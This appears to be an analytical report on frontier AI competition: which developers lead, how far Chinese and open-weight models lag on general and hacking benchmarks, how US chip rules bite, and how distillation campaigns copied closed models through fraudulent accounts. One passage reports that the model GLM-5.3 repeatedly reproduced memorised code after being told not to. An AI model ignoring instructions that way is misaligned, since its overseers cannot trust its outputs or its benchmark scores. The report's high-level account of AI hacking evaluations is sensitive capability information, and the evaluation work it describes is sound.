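| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 151–164 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 148–159 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.16 | 147–159 | 9.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 148–157 | 9.4 |

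OpenAI had three near-peers within 5 points, all American, and six within 10 points, half of them Chinese. Epoch AI calculates that the pace of progress since September 2024 has been 14 points a year. At that pace, 5 points is about four months of progress and 10 points is about eight and a half months.

A near-peer is supposed to be able to take the lead with one release, so past releases give some idea of where to set the cut-off. Before Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model was about 6.5 points behind GPT-4, and before Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's was about as far behind o1. No developer in the record has taken the lead from further back. A cut-off of 6.5 points gives the same three American near-peers in May as a cut-off of 5, while the three Chinese companies would have needed to overcome a larger gap than any developer has so far.

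The count of near-peers is uncertain, though less so than the intervals suggest. Even the first and last models in the table have overlapping intervals, since OpenAI's runs down to 156 and GLM-5.1's runs up to 157, but a paired comparison of two models is more precise than their separate intervals. Re-estimates alone can also change the count. In the July table, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark were 6.2 and 6.7 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, although none of the three companies had released a better model in the meantime. Anthropic, whose Fable 5 was almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, was then the only near-peer within 5 points. The count at 10 points was still six.

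### How Meta and xAI moved in and out of contention

Meta fell out of the leading group in April 2025. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, nearly 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the previous December. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version on Arena instead of the one it released, which made the disappointment worse. It then reorganised its AI research, put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge, and hired researchers from its rivals on very large pay packages.

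A year later Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 in the July table, 3.3 points behind the leader at the time. The top score had risen by 13 points in those 12 months, and Meta's by more than 21. So a company can make up most of a 12-point gap in a year, but few could copy Meta, which had an enormous advertising business to pay for the staff and computers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way on this index. It was founded only in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.1, level with OpenAI's o3, which was then 12 weeks old. In November its Grok 4.1 set a record on Arena with 1,483 points. According to *The November Revolution*, the record lasted one day, until Gemini 3 scored 1,501. By April 2026 xAI had reached only 148.9 on Epoch AI's index, with a beta version of Grok 4.3. That was less than two points above Grok 4 and nine points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

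A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to explain why xAI was overtaken. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, imply that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored 2.9 points higher. This suggests that computing power alone doesn't decide who stays in front, though staying there may still require a lot of it. xAI may have recovered since. In August 2026, under the name SpaceXAI, it released Grok 4.6 and claimed that the model matched Claude Fable 5, 9to5Mac reported.

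### Whether frequent changes mean that the companies are equal

Release dates can make the lead keep changing hands even if the companies are not nearly equal. They may well be nearly equal, but the changes in the lead are not enough to show it.

Suppose two companies are always equally advanced and both gain 1.2 points a month. Each releases a model every four months, two months after the other's last release. Every release then takes the lead by 2.4 points, so the lead changes hands every two months even though the companies are equally advanced. If one company is instead a month behind, its releases still take the lead, by 1.2 points, because the other company's latest model is two months old. In general, if companies release their best work as soon as it is ready, a follower can take the lead whenever its lag is shorter than the time since the leader's last release.

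This means a change in the lead limits how far behind the follower could have been. Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 Pro 42 days after OpenAI released it, so Google was at most about six weeks behind. But that limit applies only if GPT-5 Pro was OpenAI's best model when it was released. A company that holds back a finished model for six months could be half a year further ahead than its releases suggest.

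OpenAI announced o3 and showed its test results on 20 December 2024, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Google's 22 days in the lead fell between those dates. The o3 that OpenAI released was not identical to the version shown in December, but it scored about two points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google probably never had the best model in existence that spring.

A less clear case comes from April 2026, when Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's in-house version of the index gave the model 159.2 points, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The best released model had 157.9 on Epoch AI's scale until late that month. The two scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic's version also uses internal benchmarks, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

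OpenAI took the lead back from Google after 22 and 23 days, and from Anthropic on the same day. These quick recoveries are about what a regular release schedule would produce, so they don't necessarily mean that OpenAI kept a better model in reserve. It released a new best model about every 53 days between April 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, if a rival overtook it on a random day, OpenAI's next one would follow about 27 days later on average.

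The size of each improvement might be more revealing. A company that releases models as it finishes them should usually gain more after a longer wait, while a company with a reserve can release just enough to get back in front. OpenAI's five steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro look like this:

| New best model | Days since the previous one | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 65 | 4.2 |
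| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.4 |

The waiting time explains very little here. The largest gain came just after Google had taken the lead. That would fit a company that had something in reserve, but also one that worked harder because it was losing, and five steps are too few to tell which.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. For each developer, an evaluator would need to know when its best model finished training, when staff or outside partners first used it, and how it scored then on tests common to all the developers. The date of partner access alone would help. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, selected partners had Fable 5.2 in preview for some time before 9 November, so Anthropic reached that level earlier than the public record implies. If the order of the companies still kept changing by these internal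 dates, it would be much safer to infer that they are nearly equal. If one company came first nearly every time, the public changes of leader would mostly reflect when it chose to release its models.

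## How fast open-weight and Chinese models have caught up

The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are different measures, although news reports often treat open-weight and Chinese models as one group. The open-weight lag is the gap between the best closed model and the best model that anyone can download. The Chinese lag is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whether or not its developer publishes it. In 2026 the two lags have been nearly the same, because the American leaders keep their best models closed while Chinese developers publish most of theirs.

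The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag can diverge quickly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, so for up to 11 days China had a model near the frontier that nobody could download. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it set up a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners. If Chinese developers regularly delayed or restricted access to their weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if China fell no further behind.

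Whether the best open-weight model is Chinese or American can depend on the test. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5%. On CAISI's other hacking test, Kimi led by 50.5% to 42.2%.

The Chinese lag matters for the hope that AIs will check one another because it shows whether developers outside American control could resist an American system. The open-weight lag shows what AI everyone else could use, from hospitals to small countries.

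### The British study of hacking ability

Kimi K2 Thinking was noticeably behind the leading models in late 2025. It scored below Claude Opus 4, a model more than five months older, on hacking tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests how well models fix faults in real software. In mathematics, it scored 93% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, against 92% for GPT-5, but 84% on OTIS-AIME 2025, where GPT-5 again scored 92%.

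The best evidence that the lag in hacking then shrank is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. It tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well.

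AISI first tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person who is new to security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the test with 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were still closest to the same closed models.

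AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an AI has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

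AISI therefore concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. But one of AISI's own results falls outside this range. On the long task, a simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on that task, compared with five months on the short ones.

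AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The cause makes little difference to whether one AI could hold off another, since a defender also has to keep working for hours without losing track. AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The 2025 baseline comes from internal tests, so the improvement is harder to check than the current lag.

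The larger limitation is that the comparison ends with closed models from February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI measured the size of the jump in its July report. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2, which was four months behind by one measure, scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

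Open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, though the extra attempts help only with tasks that V4 Pro can sometimes solve.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

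A week after Kimi K3 launched, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of it. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report had GLM-5.2 at 21%, so scores can vary by a few points between runs, but Kimi's lead is larger than that. Kimi was still far behind the best American models, which achieved the most serious outcome the benchmark records on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi never achieved it.

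The models ranked in a similar order on the simulated network. On average, Kimi reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten. An attacker who can try ten times may need only one success, but a defender needs a system that works nearly every time, so the average matters more than the best attempt in judging whether a follower's AI could protect anyone. Real networks would be harder for all of these models to attack, because the simulated one has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

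GLM-5.3 came out in August, and estimates of how far it lags differ. Z.ai reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai could presumably test only the public versions of those models, whose safeguards block some hacking requests, so the comparison probably favors GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular later found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which is another reason to be wary of its scores on known flaws.

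Irregular's own tests showed a wider gap. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, though the two sets of attacks differed. But Anthropic found GLM-5.3 close to its own Mythos model. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, and Mythos did so in 14%. Anthropic has an interest in warning about Chinese open models, but it has little reason to understate its own model's abilities.

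The same article gives the US government's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built for hacking. The estimates may differ only because they count back from different dates. If the government counted from GLM-5.3's release in August 2026 and Barry from October, the government matched the model to the leading models of April and Barry to those of March or April, so they agree about how good it is. If both counted from the release, Barry put GLM-5.3 at the level the leading models had reached in early 2026, which AISI thought GLM-5.2 had already matched.

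A model that trails by either amount can still do harm. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare by repairing their systems.

### What the estimates show together

Where an evaluator named only an equivalent older model, the lag in this table is the time between the two release dates.

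| Date | Who estimated | Model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | AISI | Open-weight releases of that period | Hacking | 6–10 |
| November 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, software | More than 5 |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
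| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General | 4.4–5.3 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| After August 2026 | US government | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Because the evaluators used different tests and rules, only repeated measurements by the same evaluator can show a trend. The best example is AISI's two ranges, which show the lag in hacking falling by two or three months in about a year. CAISI's general estimates also fell, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4 Pro but was ahead of it by about four months of American progress. That is fast, but two releases from different companies are too few to establish a trend.

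The numbers from August onwards do not show that the gap has narrowed or widened. GLM-5.3 is either about as far behind as GLM-5.2 was or somewhat further behind, depending on the estimate.

### From third place to ninth

In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it was ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had newer models, according to The Korea Times article *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between the US and China "narrow and fragile".

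The ranking counts models, and one company can hold several places, so Kimi's drop of six places in two months can overstate how far Moonshot fell among developers. If those four companies own all eight models above Kimi, Moonshot fell only from third to fifth. It still lost ground, and did so before anyone reported delays in China.

The third place also depended on the choice of index. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models are strong. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on that index but never on Epoch AI's. Such extrapolations are fragile, but they show how two people could look at the same releases and disagree about whether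 Chinese models will take the lead.

In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That gap of 18 points is twice the one in June, when GLM-5.2 trailed by nine. But some of the apparent widening is due to a change in Artificial Analysis's method since June, because Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up.

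### Chip rules and late releases

In November the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to supply them with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for some American firms. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, estimated that rented capacity could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

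Reuters then reported that two of China's best developers were running late (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date and hoped to release it by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months, but it expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. That could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027.

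All of this comes from unnamed sources. The rule cannot explain most of what has already happened, because it took effect on 19 November and data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain licences. One of Reuters' sources attributed GLM-5.5's delay partly to American developers' defences against distillation, which would have slowed Z.ai with or without the rule. The forecast for Moonshot applies only if the company loses all access, which it is trying to avoid by renting in Europe and approaching Chinese chipmakers.

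The rule seems to be affecting the market. In *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report published by The Business Times, Ronit Jain says Asian data centres that relied on Chinese customers are now trying to sell to American ones. Jain's company, Liquid Compute, is building an exchange for computing capacity. If the data centres succeed, American developers will gain some of the computing power that Chinese developers lose. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, but it had already been falling in October, before the rule existed.

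In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lagged by three to six months. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, but it offers no calculation, and nobody has yet measured a nine-month lag in a model affected by the rule.

Longer intervals between releases could produce a lag of that size. Suppose a developer is five months behind the leader on the day of each release, and the leader advances steadily. If the developer releases a model every six months, its lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. China's overall lag would grow less than any one developer's, because another Chinese company may release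 a model in between.

### The case that China is still closing in

Chinese accounts of the autumn are very different. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the country's state-run English newspaper, leads with Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of a 3% gap. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. Zhang cites no test for either figure. The earlier one looks too high, since Epoch AI found no lag longer than 14 months since 2023. If the gap was smaller to begin with, China has caught up by less than Zhang's figures imply.

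Other Chinese experts in the article are less confident. Yu Xiaohui, who used to head a government research academy, says Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. This fits the results from CAISI and AISI, where Chinese models did best on short questions and worst on long tasks. Tang Jie, also of Tsinghua, says China still has to catch up in high-end chips and the basic design of AI systems. The article appeared in early October, so none of them was responding to the chip rule.

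There are better reasons to doubt that the rule will do lasting damage. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* found loopholes in it. For example, Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes Nvidia's halt to shipments in the region as temporary. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November, a model with 750 billion parameters that, by Z.ai's account, performs like models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm that, Z.ai may need less of the hardware it is losing.

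The rule also came after years of export controls that failed to stop Chinese developers from catching up, partly because they could rent the chips they could not import. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. Their progress so far is therefore a poor guide to how they would do under effective controls.

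### Beyond the United States and China

Unlike another American or Chinese company, a developer in a third country could not be ordered to stop by either government. Mistral, in France, is the most obvious candidate. It has trained its own models since 2023, and it published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Mistral Large 4 would make Europe a third center of leading AI development only if outside testers placed it within a few months of the leaders. The developers that Tom's Hardware names between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are all American (OpenAI, Google and Meta). scaling01 leaves Europe out of the comparison, arguing that Europe has the money and talent but has not seriously tried to compete.

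Other countries have instead gained access to models built elsewhere. Over 30 days in September and October, users of the OpenRouter marketplace sent about 85 trillion tokens through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, more than through any other model. Any government or company with enough hardware can run the best Chinese open model and keep running it even if its developer objects. But if the model is five months behind the frontier when they download it, they will be nearly a year behind six months later unless a Chinese or American developer publishes a replacement.

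People without a data centre have to use weaker models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which many people can run on their own machines, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, as does Inkling 2 Mini, a new model from the American company Thinking Machines. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, an individual's own AI could be up to a year behind, and Kokotajlo thought that even six months was probably too much for a defender.

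### Signs that the gap is closing or widening

GLM-5.5 will be an early test of whether the lag is growing. If Z.ai releases it in March 2027 and it matches GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Z.ai will be about six months behind, much as it was with GLM-5.2. If it only matches Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the lag will have grown to nine months, as Tom's Hardware guessed.

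scaling01's forecast provides another. It expects a model from Moonshot or Z.ai to reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on Epoch AI's index around the end of December 2026, and its range for the slower of the two ends on 21 April 2027. If neither has reached 161 by then, Chinese progress will have slowed by more than the forecast's margin of error allows.

For hacking, the simplest sign of catching up would be an open-weight model that completes AISI's simulated network in six or seven attempts out of ten, as the best closed models had by July. The date of that result would give a lag on a long task that AISI has kept the same, which is more informative than another place in a ranking. The leaders' scores on the same day would show whether the level gap had shrunk too.

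Comparing delays across companies could also show what is causing them. If the cause is the chip shortage, Moonshot should be delayed more than developers that own chips, because it rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. If the cause is that American models have become harder to copy, the companies that copied the most should have the longest delays, however many chips they have.

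## Copying through distillation as a limit on how long a lead lasts

Distillation gives a follower some of a leader's ability without revealing how the leader produced it. The follower needs only the leader's outputs, which a developer provides whenever it sells access to a model. Ho thought distillation helped followers more than any other method, and three US agencies now call it the core of Chinese AI development. Nobody has shown publicly how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation, but the way it works puts some limits on the amount.

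### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method distillation in 2015. They wanted a small model that needed less computing power to run than a large one. They trained the small model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that the large model, the teacher, gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A teacher that sees a photo of a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The student can learn from these probabilities which things resemble one another, information that the label "car" doesn't contain.

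For a language model, the possible answers are the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the student's loss at that point in the text is

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Training changes the student to make L smaller, and L is smallest when q equals p for every token. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words 60%, 30% and 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is about 0.99 (using natural logarithms), and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

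The teacher's probabilities contain a surprising amount of information. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student. After they corrected its bias against guessing 3, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had seen none in training. It had learned roughly what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

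Customers of a closed model usually see only its text. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a student trained on this text has the loss −log q(v), where v is the token the teacher wrote. Averaged over enough samples, this loss equals the first one, so the student has the same target. But the student learns much less from each example, and might need dozens of samples to estimate the 60/30/10 split that the probabilities give directly.

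A student model learns more from samples that include the teacher's reasoning. A written solution to a maths problem gives the student hundreds of steps to imitate, while the final answer may be a single number, which is little help in solving the next problem.

### Why copying costs less than discovery

A developer that trains a model to reason by reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to find good answers. If the model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average for each success. A follower can instead train its model on the answers of a stronger one. If the stronger model solves the same problems 80% of the time, it needs an average of 1.25 attempts for each success. The follower also avoids paying for the methods that the leader tried and abandoned.

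Alibaba's Qwen team measured the saving in 2025, using a small model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Distilling a larger Qwen model into the same small model raised its score from 55.0% to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. This form of distillation uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token of the student's own attempts, so a company could not do quite the same with a closed model. The comparison also leaves out the GPU time used to train the teacher, but a follower that copies someone else's model doesn't have to do that training.

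DeepSeek found a similar advantage using only sampled text. It trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, one by reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 samples prepared with the help of its own model, R1. Most of the samples were step-by-step reasoning. On the same competition, the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, the copy trained on the samples scored 72.6%, and R1 scored 79.8%.

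Buying that many samples would be cheap. At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 samples would total 4 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6.

Leading developers forbid customers to train competing models this way, but a single request rarely reveals its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Copying can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese developer MiniMax was distilling Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

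Distillation therefore tends to keep a follower's lag steady in time, but not necessarily in capability. If a follower needs three months to collect samples, train on them and release the result, it can stay about three months behind the leader's released models in whatever it copies. If AI research assistants tripled the leader's pace, the capability gap in points would triple too, unless the follower also learned to copy three times as fast.

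### What the student cannot copy

In 2023, distillation looked like a poor way to catch up with closed models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of output, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had picked up its confident style without much of its ability. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The researchers concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

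In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it think for longer. Gemini scored 60.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected, instead of the best 1,000, raised the 50.0% only to 53.3%. Each of the competition's 30 questions is worth more than three percentage points, so small differences in score mean little. But 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model competition mathematics. The base model must already have known most of what it needed, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge in longer chains of reasoning.

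So a follower still has to pay for a good base model before distillation can help it much. Distilled samples could replace little of the training that a base model needs. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Even if each contained 1,000 useful tokens, the total would be 151 billion, about 0.4% of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained its Qwen3 base models.

The student also learns mainly about situations that appear in the samples it trains on, which matters most on long tasks. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of making a mistake that leads to a situation those samples don't cover. It will get through 100 steps without such a mistake only 37% of the time. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps of AISI's simulated network attack and then stalled. This problem could explain the stall, but so could too little training on long tasks.

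A follower can reduce the problem by letting its student make attempts and paying to have the teacher grade them. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning. A student can also learn from several teachers and end up with a better mix of skills than any of them. But to do something that no teacher can do, the student needs training of its own, and the follower again has to pay for discovery.

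The highest-scoring model isn't always the best teacher. In 2025, Etash Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on reasoning data and found that models trained on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B did better than those trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, even though R1 itself scored higher on tests. This weakens the case for withholding a leading model's outputs, because followers may do nearly as well with an open model, which can't be withdrawn once it's released.

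Anthropic's more recent *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the samples contain little about either subject. It also reports significant gains from fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected. Both findings are plausible, since general reasoning helps across subjects, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the gains were or how the experiments were designed.

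### The evidence that Chinese developers copy

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work (Liu 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Later that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

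By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and published counts for five of them. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their traffic continued throughout the three months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
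| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange produces a new training example. During one ten-day period, for example, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept Claude's responses for training. Moonshot also showed these responses to its customers, who believed they were using Kimi. The other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax, obtained conversations through the market for resold access. SenseTime bought them from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company.

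If Anthropic is right about the forwarding, an evaluator who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own service might have been testing Claude part of the time. This could make a follower look closer to the leader than it was, although there is no sign that it affected any published score. CAISI avoids this risk by downloading the weights and running them itself.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI joined the accusations with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's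 well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That may be true, but DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, and Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the list cannot explain how the original R1 became so good. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use and build on.

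China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Li's (2026) *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* reports that the ministry also said developers everywhere use distillation and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry has a point that the practice is common. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's claim that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models. But the ministry's argument doesn't address the allegation that Chinese companies used false identities and stolen payment details to distill models.

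The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and none of the six answered The Next Web's questions for *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had partly denied copying a year earlier, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that might contain other AIs' text.

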